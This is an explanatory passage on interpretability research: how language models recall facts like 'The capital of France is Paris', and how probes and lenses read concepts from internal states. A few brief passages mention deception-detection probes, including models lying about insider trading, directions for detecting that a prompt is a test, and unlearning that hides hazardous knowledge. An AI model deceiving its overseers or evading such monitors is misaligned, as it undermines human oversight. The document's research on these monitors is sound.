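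The country stage disappears when the model can copy the answer from the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues added "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to the prompt, the top token changed directly from "St" to "Warsaw" at layer 16. MLP layers matter much less for copying. In another task, BLOOM had to name an object's colour, either exactly as it appeared in the prompt ("brown") or with a capital letter ("Brown"). Removing 24 MLP layers reduced accuracy by 17% on the copied words and by 73%, to 1%, on the capitalised words.

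Merullo and colleagues suggest that attention heads first copy the country to the final token and that an MLP layer then converts it into the capital. Geva and colleagues found that the heads usually supply the answer, and that MLP layers produced the answer as their top token for only 31.3% of prompts. The two groups used different prompts and versions of GPT-2, and Merullo and colleagues did not resolve how the two mechanisms interact.

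### One vector for many capitals

In the Polish example, the MLP in layer 19 changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector to the state. Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and tested it on other countries. They used meaningless prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which do not mention capitals and lead the model to predict "China". While the model processed each prompt, they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector.

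The vector from the question about Poland now promoted "Beijing". Across all the countries, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to about third, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had not come from a question about US states either, but the correct state capital still rose from about 17th place to fourth.

It may seem odd that one vector can produce different capitals. Adding it changes the score of each token by a fixed amount, whatever the country, if we ignore the rescaling of the state and the effects of later heads. The vector therefore cannot contain the fact that Beijing belongs to China. That fact has to come from the state. With invented scores, the addition could work like this:

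| Token | Score in a state for China | Change from the vector | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Beijing | 6 | +5 | 11 |
| Poland | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Warsaw | 2 | +5 | 7 |

The vector promotes all capitals equally, and "Beijing" wins because the state for China already favoured it over "Warsaw". The measured starting position of about tenth place fits this account. So does one of the model's errors, "Vienna" for Armenia, where the vector promoted capitals but the state did not favour the right one strongly enough.

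The vector had no real effect in about 37% of the world-capital cases. Merullo and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 Medium only weakly associated some countries with their capitals. In GPT-J, vectors found in the same way worked less well for capitals. The researchers also found no sign of the mechanism for relations that, unlike the capital relation, are not one-to-one. For example, several countries can share an official language.

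### How weak contributions add up to "Paris"

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, offer an account in which both attention heads and MLP layers supply part of the answer. Because the last state is a sum of outputs, the score of "Paris" is also a sum. If *u* is the row of the unembedding for "Paris", then, apart from rescaling,

score of "Paris" = *u* · starting vector + *u* · (output of the first component) + *u* · (output of the second component) + …

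The size of each term is the component's direct contribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could also separate the subject's contribution to that output from the relation's. They applied this mainly to Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "Fact: Germany has capital city".

Some heads, called subject heads, take their contribution almost entirely from the subject, by a ratio of more than ten to one. They copy facts about the subject even when the prompt calls for something else. One head still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another copied several facts about countries, including their currencies and cities.

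Relation heads take information from the words for the relation and promote many possible answers. After "has the capital city", these heads promoted many cities, and the cities they promoted most hardly changed with the country. Mixed heads take information from both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the final token promoted many possible answers to the relation, without promoting the correct one more than the others. This agrees with the explanation of the saved vector above, in which the MLP's output promotes capitals in general.

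These invented contributions illustrate the sum for France:

| Source of the contribution | "Paris" | "French" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The subject heads can't separate "Paris" from "French", and the relation heads can't separate it from "London". But the total scores would give "Paris" a probability of about 94% if these were the only three tokens, because the softmax magnifies differences between scores. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training favours this arrangement because several simple mechanisms are easier to learn than a single precise one, and small boosts to wrong answers do little harm.

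Their account also explains why the earlier experiments could seem to disagree. Geva and colleagues counted a contribution only if its top token was the answer. That rule would exclude both the subject heads and the relation heads in the table, although together they supply more than half of the score.

The method measures only direct contributions, so it misses components whose output affects the answer through later components. The dataset was small and hand-written, and included prompts for which the correct answer was merely among the model's top ten. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. In prompts like the German one, the relation words come after the subject, so their states can already contain information about the subject, whereas the state at "capital" in "The capital of France is" can contain nothing about France.

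### "Capital of" as a single linear map

The steps from "France" to "Paris" involve many heads and MLP layers, and most of those computations are nonlinear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether their combined effect is nevertheless simple. Let **s** be the state at the subject token in a middle layer and **o** the final token's state after the last layer. For some relations, they found, one affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by an addition) is a good approximation:

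**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

The matrix *W* and the vector **b** are specific to the relation, so the same pair should map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Researchers call such a map a linear relational embedding.

To find *W*, Hernandez and colleagues used the model's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of **o** changes when one slightly changes the *j*th number of **s**. Software can calculate it from the model's weights and a single prompt. If **s**₀ is the state for one subject and *F*(**s**₀) the resulting final state, then

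*W* = ∂**o**/∂**s** at **s**₀, and **b** = *F*(**s**₀) − *W***s**₀

With single numbers instead of vectors, this is the tangent to a curve. For *F*(*s*) = *s*² and *s*₀ = 3, the slope is 6 and *b* is 9 − 18 = −9. At *s* = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61. At *s* = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. A tangent taken at France's state will always be accurate for states very close to it, so the test is whether it also works for Japan's.

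Hernandez and colleagues calculated *W* and **b** for eight subjects of each relation and averaged the results. Each prompt included the other seven subjects as solved examples to show which relation was meant. The averaged map tended to underestimate changes, probably because the model rescales its states, so they multiplied *W* by a constant greater than 1.

They tested the method on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, using only the facts that the model recalled correctly (about 5,500 out of 11,000). A map counted as faithful for a subject if it gave the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, they found maps that were faithful for a majority of subjects. For others, such as a company's CEO, the maps often failed even though the model answered correctly.

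A map from the subject's starting vector did much worse than one from a middle layer, which is more evidence that the early layers add necessary information. Adding a fixed vector to the subject's state, without a matrix, also did worse. Merullo and colleagues added their vector at the final token, after attention had already moved information there from the subject, so their results don't conflict with this one.

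A faithful map summarises the effect of many layers and does not have to correspond to any single component. Chughtai and colleagues found a plausible counterpart in the subject heads, though, whose matrices can decode facts linearly from the subject's state. Hernandez and colleagues inverted their maps to edit a subject's state, which tests whether the map describes causes as well as correlations.

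Later work suggests that the original success rate depended partly on the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more examples of each relation, at every layer. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which counts a correct answer as 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. At the best layer, the average ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, and maps from the middle and late layers scored considerably higher than maps from the starting vectors. Facts can therefore be linearly decodable even when a Jacobian computed from eight examples does not show it. But a trained map may also pick up information that the model does not use.

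The form of the map also varies with the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that, for relations between forms of a word, the averaged Jacobian works nearly as well without the added vector **b**. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that the linearity of relations changes with depth, consistent with a general progression from surface properties of language to abstract ones.

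### Recall in newer models

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are far smaller than current models, and the roles of attention and MLP layers vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families by interfering with these layers. It confirmed that early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-type models depended more on attention. The claim that MLP layers collect the facts and attention moves them is therefore better supported for the GPT family than for language models in general.

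The November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap looked at recall neuron by neuron. They could interpret the several paths through which a model recalls a fact because most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. Earlier findings that many components share the work, including those of Chughtai and colleagues, had been used to argue against studying individual neurons, since no single neuron should reveal much about a fact spread over many. In the study, the model usually got a fact wrong only after many neurons were changed.

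In the additive account, several paths can each raise the score of "Paris", so switching off one lowers the score but may still leave "Paris" as the top token. A small effect from removing a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in recall. Neurons can also encode intermediate steps. When a question requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons map the city to the state, and steering them can change the answer.

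A model can also contain a fact and fail to retrieve it. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a path from "France" to "Paris" works in only one direction. This may help explain why models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A" (the reversal curse). Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which aim to delete hazardous knowledge, seemed to hide it instead.

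Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a small change in wording can matter. A model trained on sentences like "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". They first trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts only as statements. Both models then learned new facts from identical statements. The two models recalled the new facts about equally well from statements, but differed sharply on the other forms.

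Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the state just before the answer (at "is" in our example). In the model trained on five forms, different wordings of the same request led to more similar states. Changing this state could make the model recall a fact it had already learned or prevent it from doing so, and the same effect carried over to other facts and relations, such as from capitals to currencies. The final token's state therefore seems to contain information, at least partly independent of the country, about how to retrieve an answer.

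### What the state at "is" holds at each depth

The table below combines results from several models and applies them to the prompt "The capital of France is", because no experiment has followed all of these concepts through one model for that prompt. "Measured" means that researchers observed the step in similar prompts, so even those entries depend on France behaving like the countries and subjects they tested.

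| Depth | Contents of the state at "is" | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | The starting vector of "is", with no information about France | Known from the design of the model |
| Before the main transfer from "France" | The request | Measured for relations in general by Geva and colleagues; inferred for "capital of" |
| Middle layers (15–18 of 0–23 in GPT-2 Medium) | The country, as the top token | Measured for questions about capitals by Merullo and colleagues |
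| About two-thirds of the way through | The capital, as it overtakes the country | Measured by Merullo and colleagues |
| Upper layers | Weaker support for other capitals, such as "London" | Measured in Pythia-2.8b by Chughtai and colleagues |
| Upper layers | Other facts about France, such as its location in Europe | Inferred from subject heads that copy several facts about a country |
| Last layers | "Paris", as a stable top token | Measured for other capitals by Merullo and colleagues |
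| Last layers | A remaining trace of the country | Inferred, since a lower rank for "France" does not mean that later layers removed its direction |

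## Finding the France direction with labelled prompts

To find a direction for France, researchers can run a model on prompts that involve France and on matched prompts that don't, record its activations, and look for a consistent difference between the two groups. This requires labels for the prompts but no knowledge of the model's weights. The main difficulty is making sure the difference comes from France and not from something that usually accompanies it.

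### Collecting the states

The first step is to write the prompts in pairs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", or "She moved to France in 2010" and "She moved to Peru in 2010". The two prompts in a pair should match except for the country, because any other regular difference between the France prompts and the others can become part of the direction.

The next choice is which token to probe. At "France", even the starting vector identifies the word, so a probe can succeed before the model has computed anything. At "is", a probe can succeed only after attention has copied some information about the country there. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the final token for 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a place is in Italy, the United Kingdom or the United States. The layer must also be chosen, and in Gemma-2-9B,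 an open Google model with 42 layers, the paper's probes did best at layer 20.

The model then processes every prompt, and software saves one state for each. Some prompts must be kept out of training to test the finished probe. Kantamneni and colleagues kept at least 100 test examples per task and scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also held back some training examples to choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. When they had more than 128 training examples, they held back a fifth. With 13 to 128, they split the examples into six parts and held back each in turn.

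### Fitting a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means, which averages the states in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = (mean state for France) − (mean state for other countries)

Suppose a state has only three numbers, and the means are (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for France and (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) for other countries. The direction is the difference between the means, (1.5, 0, −0.5). Its dot product with the France mean is 2.5, and with the other mean it is 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.25. A new state (1.8, 0.4, 1.1) scores 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 2.15, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as France.

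Logistic regression also multiplies the state by a direction, but it turns the result into a probability:

*p*(France) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to give the correct labels as high a probability as possible. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. With *w* = (1.5, 0, −0.5) and *b* = −1.25, the new state gets σ(0.9), or a 71% probability of France.

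A support vector machine, or SVM, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. If *y* is +1 for France and −1 for other countries, it minimises

½|*w*|² + *C* × the sum over all prompts of max(0, 1 − *y*(*w* · *h* + *b*))

The constant *C* sets how much weight a prompt on the wrong side gets relative to the width of the gap. A prompt far on the correct side adds nothing to the sum, so the direction depends on the hard cases near the boundary, whereas a difference in means counts every prompt equally.

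These methods can give different directions because a classifier also takes noise into account. Suppose that the three numbers vary independently, following bell curves with variances of 2.25, 1 and 0.25 in both groups. The best linear classifier then divides each entry of the difference in means by that number's variance, which gives (0.67, 0, −2). It relies mostly on the third number, which differs less between the groups than the first but is much less noisy. Its cosine with the difference in means is 0.6. With enough prompts, logistic regression would approach this direction. The direction is better for detecting France, but adding it to a state would mainly lower the third number, whereas real France prompts differ mainly in having a higher first number.

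Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with four methods that are more flexible or elaborate, including small neural networks. At layer 20, logistic regression most often had the highest AUC.

### A direction for "located in France"

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found directions for concepts such as "located in country: France" without fitting a classifier. They started from linear relational embeddings, the maps **o** ≈ *W***s** + **b** from the previous section. For "Paris is located in the country of", **s** is the state at "Paris" and **o** is the state at "France". Inverting the map gives the state that a city should have if the answer is France:

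*v* = the average of *W*†(**o** − **b**) over training prompts whose answer is France

They then scaled *v* to length 1. *W*† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse of *W* that keeps only the 192 directions *W* transmits most strongly. In Llama-2-7b, this drops over 95% of all directions. Performance peaked with about 200 directions kept. An ordinary inverse would be a poor choice because if *W* shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, the inverse magnifies any noise along it by 1,000.

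Chanin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. They averaged **o** over all the tokens of the answer and took it from layer 21 of Llama-2-7b, whereas the original maps used the last layer. Using the last layer and only the first token reduced the accuracy of the directions from 0.81 to 0.74.

To test the directions as detectors, they took the state at the last token of a new subject's name, in layer 17, and calculated its dot product with the direction for every possible answer. The highest score counted as the prediction. To test whether the directions could change the output, they subtracted the direction for the correct answer at the subject token in every layer and added one for a random alternative, such as Germany. The edit succeeded if it made "Germany" more probable than "France". For comparison, they ran the same tests with an SVM and with a plain average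 of the states for each answer:

| Method | Llama-2-7b: accuracy | Llama-2-7b: output changed | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: output changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

In Llama-2-7b, the advantage over the SVM was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data. In GPT-J, this was true only for changing the output. The SVM was slightly more accurate in two of the five splits when every test example counted equally.

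These scores are averages over many relations, including facts, common sense and implicit biases, so they don't measure how well the France direction itself worked. They also apply to the subject token, here a city, rather than the final token. Chanin and colleagues excluded one-to-one relations such as country and capital. France has only one capital, so no second example would be left for the test. The experiment therefore supports a direction for "this city is in France" at the city's name, but not a France direction at "is" in "The capital of France is".

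The averaging method in the table is also weaker than a difference in means, because it doesn't subtract the average for other countries. The averages for French and German cities probably have much in common, because all the states belong to cities. Once each average is scaled to length 1, the difference between them is short, which may be one reason the edits so often failed.

Directions from earlier layers changed the model's output more often, while those from later layers, up to layer 19, were more accurate detectors. When Chanin and colleagues calculated *W* from a single prompt, accuracy was 0.69 if that prompt had a different answer from the concept and 0.31 if it had the same one. A map calculated from a prompt about a Chinese city would therefore be a better basis for the France direction than one calculated from a prompt about a French city. The researchers don't know why, but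 suspect that a different answer keeps the map from fitting one example too closely.

They also warn that a correct answer doesn't prove the model has the concept. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. Similarly, a model could place a town in France because the town's name looks French.

### What the probe may detect instead of France

If a state is a sum of concept directions, the difference in means contains every concept that is stronger on average in one group than in the other. Suppose that France has strength 3 in all the France prompts and is absent from the rest. "The text is in French" has strength 2 in 40% of the France prompts and in 5% of the others. Europe has strength 1 in all the France prompts and in a quarter of the others. The difference in means is then

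3 × France + 0.7 × French text + 0.75 × Europe

Writing all the prompts in English would remove the second term, and comparing France only with other European countries would remove the third. Other correlates are harder to remove. If the model adds "Paris" to the state at every mention of France, no choice of comparison countries will separate the two, so we would also need prompts in which Paris appears without France.

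A contrast set is a group of prompts that share a correlate with the concept but differ in the concept itself. For France, it could include the following:

| What the probe may detect | Prompts that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The word "France" | "The country between Spain and Belgium is"; "The novelist Anatole France was" |
| The French language | French text about Japan; English text about France |
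| Paris | "The heiress Paris Hilton is"; "The city of Paris, Texas, is" |
| Europe | The same sentences about Spain, Belgium and Germany |
| Countries in general | The same sentences about Peru and Japan |

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains why the choice of negative examples matters. If a dataset for "politician" contains only people, a probe can't separate politicians from political content in general. If the negatives are random words, few of them are about people, so the probe can't separate politicians from other people. Random words would cause the same problem for France, because a probe that detects any country would look like one that detects France.

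The paper also found neurons that mixed a country with things correlated with it. One responded to French text and, in other languages, to French names and words closely associated with France. Another seemed to identify ice hockey players but turned out to respond to Canada.

A contrast set can rule out only the alternatives it contains. To find neurons for phrases like "social security", the researchers used 2,000 texts that ended with a phrase, 4,000 that ended with its first word and a different second word, and 4,000 with a different first word. Many neurons separated these groups almost perfectly. In a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

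Some correlates have nothing to do with meaning. In a dataset Kantamneni and colleagues studied, the ChatGPT passages ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. A single learned feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. Their logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on ordinary text. A France dataset would have the same flaw if the France prompts were complete sentences and the others were not.

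The problem also affects probes for more abstract concepts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tried to detect how well a text's writer knew a language. Performance fell by 37.9% on new collections of texts, apparently because the probes had learned the languages and topics in the training data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probes for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness back to the model features that feed them, which included features for place names, cities and French names.

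A probe can also do poorly because its labels draw the wrong distinction. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. So if a probe for "the prompt mentions France" fails at the word "is", a probe for "the question is about France" might still succeed there.

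### Too many dimensions and too few prompts

A linear probe with a threshold can fit any labels on up to 4,097 states of 4,096 numbers each, as long as the states are affinely independent. With 200 prompts, it could therefore fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, so perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the model represents France.

Unseen prompts expose this kind of overfitting only if they differ enough from the training prompts. Suppose a probe learns which cities are in France from sentences about 500 cities, and is then tested on new sentences about the same cities. It could pass by memorising whether each city is in France.

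*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Since the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by recognising individual words. For the French cities, we would randomly assign each city to group A or B and train the same type of probe to predict the group. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

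They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that identified parts of speech such as nouns and verbs:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Using fewer training examples or penalizing large weights also increased selectivity for this task. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, did not consistently increase selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to limit probes.

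Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. For the same reason, a France probe that works well in an early layer may detect little more than the word "France".

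*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking nothing like natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the study by that measure, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

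A more direct remedy for the city example is to test the probe on cities that never appear in training. A probe that has only memorised cities will then do no better than chance. France cannot be held out in this way because there is only one France, so the prompts have to vary in wording instead.

### Testing on new wording

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a difference in means depends on the wording of the prompts. The concept was whether a prompt announces that it is a test of the model. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to present the same task as ordinary use. Each of the 36 possible pairs gave a direction in each of ten small open models.

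Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, and a single task was enough to find almost the same direction as the full set. Two directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would therefore have made the result look more precise without making it more general. For France, ten different sentence patterns should be more useful than a hundred countries in the pattern "The capital of … is".

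The figure of 0.37 may be too pessimistic for France, because the word "France" can stay the same in every sentence, whereas in Noël's prompts the wording expresses the concept. But a direction that works only when that word is present would detect the word rather than the concept. In one task that Kantamneni and colleagues used, a learned feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French.

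A probe's threshold can also stop working even when the probe still ranks prompts correctly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests and found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The midpoint of 1.25 in the three-number example could fail in the same way if all the scores were higher in longer texts. AUC would not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

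The usual remedy is to keep some sentence patterns, languages or types of text entirely out of the training. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, went further and used the differences between contexts to find the direction. Their method, CARE, requires a label for the context of each training prompt, such as the language or the type of text. It learns one direction that all contexts share and a correction for each context:

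*p* = σ(*w*₀ · *h* + *w*_c · *h* + *b*)

Here *w*₀ is the shared direction and *w*_c, which must be perpendicular to *w*₀, is the correction for context *c*. An optional penalty discourages a shared direction that works much better in some contexts than in others. If a prompt's context is unknown, one can use *w*₀ alone.

One test was to detect whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases like "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". Karlekar and colleagues then removed this correlation from the test data, and finally reversed it. These are the accuracies in layer 10 of GPT-2:

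| Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction only | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE with the correction | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

A probe that detected only relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the difference in means evidently detected the clause and almost nothing about the subject. A France probe could fail in the same way if it were trained mostly on French text about France and English text about other countries.

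The correction sometimes reduces accuracy. In Ministral-3B, a small model from the company Mistral, accuracy on the reversed data was 79.4% with the shared direction alone and 6.1% with the correction. In 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, one of the two versions of CARE was significantly the most accurate method. The shared direction also did well on new data, identifying harmful prompts from an unfamiliar dataset with 79.7% accuracy in one model, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method.

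Karlekar and colleagues did not test countries. CARE needs at least a few examples that break the correlation, and someone has to identify the contexts in advance. Researchers who write their own prompts can often avoid this correlation by using every sentence pattern equally often for France and for other countries. CARE should be more useful for collected text, where France often appears with the same topics.

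### How many dimensions a probe needs

A probe on the residual stream normally gives some weight to every number in the state. If a direction of length 1 spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each weight has size 1/64. Since the residual stream has no preferred axes, a direction spread over many dimensions does not mean the model needs thousands of separate pieces of information to represent France.

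MLP activations have preferred axes, one for each neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested how few neurons a probe needs to detect a concept, using sparse probes limited to at most *k* neurons. A quick way to choose the neurons is to take those whose average activations differ most between the two groups of prompts. A slower method trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats this until only *k* are left. Both methods end by training a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

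The number of neurons needed varied greatly with the concept. Single neurons did well at identifying the language of a text or the programming language of a file. For "social security", the sum of three neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from other word pairs, although each neuron also responded to many other things. A probe that distinguished true from false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. The researchers suspect that there was no single concept of truth for the probe to find, and that it instead picked up a pattern associated with unexpected endings.

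A probe may need several neurons even without superposition. A probe for "athlete" may combine separate neurons for footballers, basketball players and so on, and a France probe could combine neurons for French cities, French politics and French food. A sparse probe can also miss neurons that carry the same information as those it has already chosen, so *k* measures how many neurons are enough for the probe, which may be fewer than the number that respond to the concept.

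Restricting a probe to fewer dimensions can also help it generalise. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception in role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception, such as lying about insider trading. It calculated the principal components of the training states, the directions along which they vary most. A probe trained on role-play and restricted to 8–15 well-chosen components did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. But choosing those components required labels from the new data. A language model that chose components without these labels found only some of them.

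### Detecting information that the model may not use

A probe can pass all these tests and still find information that has no effect on the model's answer. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in GPT-J by comparing sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Fabien tested each direction by exchanging only the part of the state along it and checking whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. Directions from ordinary classifiers trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart mostly failed. In a later note, Fabien reported that the difference in means held up reasonably well on more varied text, and better than the method proposed in the original post.

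The results from CARE also show that a method can be poor at detecting a concept but effective at changing the output. The difference in means was the most effective method for changing the output in 11 of the 30 settings, including the GPT-2 test with the reversed correlation, where it classified only 6% of the sentences correctly.

Removing what a probe finds doesn't settle whether the model uses it either. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, removing a single French-language neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which had 6.9 billion. Removing single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had little effect on the model's answers. These neurons may have been responding to facts already computed elsewhere in the model, or other neurons may have served the same function.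 A more direct test of use is to replace France with another country in the model's internal state and check whether the capital it gives changes too.

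## Reading the state without labelled prompts

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it. A probe for France measures only France, so it can't reveal an unexpected concept in the state at "is", such as the euro. Three kinds of tool can find concepts that nobody has named beforehand. Lenses translate a state into tokens, sparse autoencoders break it down into learned directions, and natural language autoencoders describe it in sentences.

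### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats the state after a middle layer as if it were the state after the last one, so it rescales the state *h* and multiplies it by the unembedding *U*:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*h*))

The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are the ones the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Merullo and colleagues, who call this method early decoding, used it when they saw the top token change from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

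*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens at first showed continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. The model may have represented the spider earlier, because the logit lens misses concepts that a middle layer encodes differently from the last layer.

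The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct for this. It learns a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the result is as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. This takes a large amount of ordinary text but no labels.

The tuned lens's training goal is also its weakness. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt had the answer "red" and required the model to think of Mars first. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers, with "Mars" only at lower ranks, if at all. In the earliest layers, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same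 for every prompt.

The tuned lens could show "Paris" early in the France prompt before the model has retrieved the capital, because the lens's trained map can predict the answer from a state that contains France and a request for a capital.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what a state causes instead of what it predicts. Like the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, it uses Jacobians, which describe how a small change in one state alters another. For layer *ℓ*, the lens needs one matrix:

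*J* = the average of ∂*h*(last layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*)

The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position *t* in each passage, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. The passages resemble the text on which models train. To read a state, one multiplies it by *J* before applying the unembedding:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, this is the logit lens.

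The product *UJ* has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the "France" row with the middle-layer state estimates how strongly that state disposes the model to write "France", now or later. The row is therefore a direction for France that can be found without labelled prompts.

On the spider prompt, *J-Space* reports that "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens output at layer 21 of Gemma and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed nothing relevant at those layers. At layer 25, the J-lens output shifted to "legs" and "claws".

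### Why averaging separates a concept from the next word

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what the state represents and how the model uses it in that prompt. A little more France in the state makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" and "French" more likely after "The language of France is". But most texts about France share the possibility that they will mention France again.

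Suppose a small step in the France direction raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in questions about capitals and leaves the score of "France" unchanged. In all other text, it raises "France" by 1 and "Paris" by 0.2. If 10 of the 1,000 passages are questions about capitals, the step raises "France" by 0.99 and "Paris" by 0.24 on average. The J-lens would label this part of the state "France", even in a prompt where its main effect is to raise the score of "Paris".

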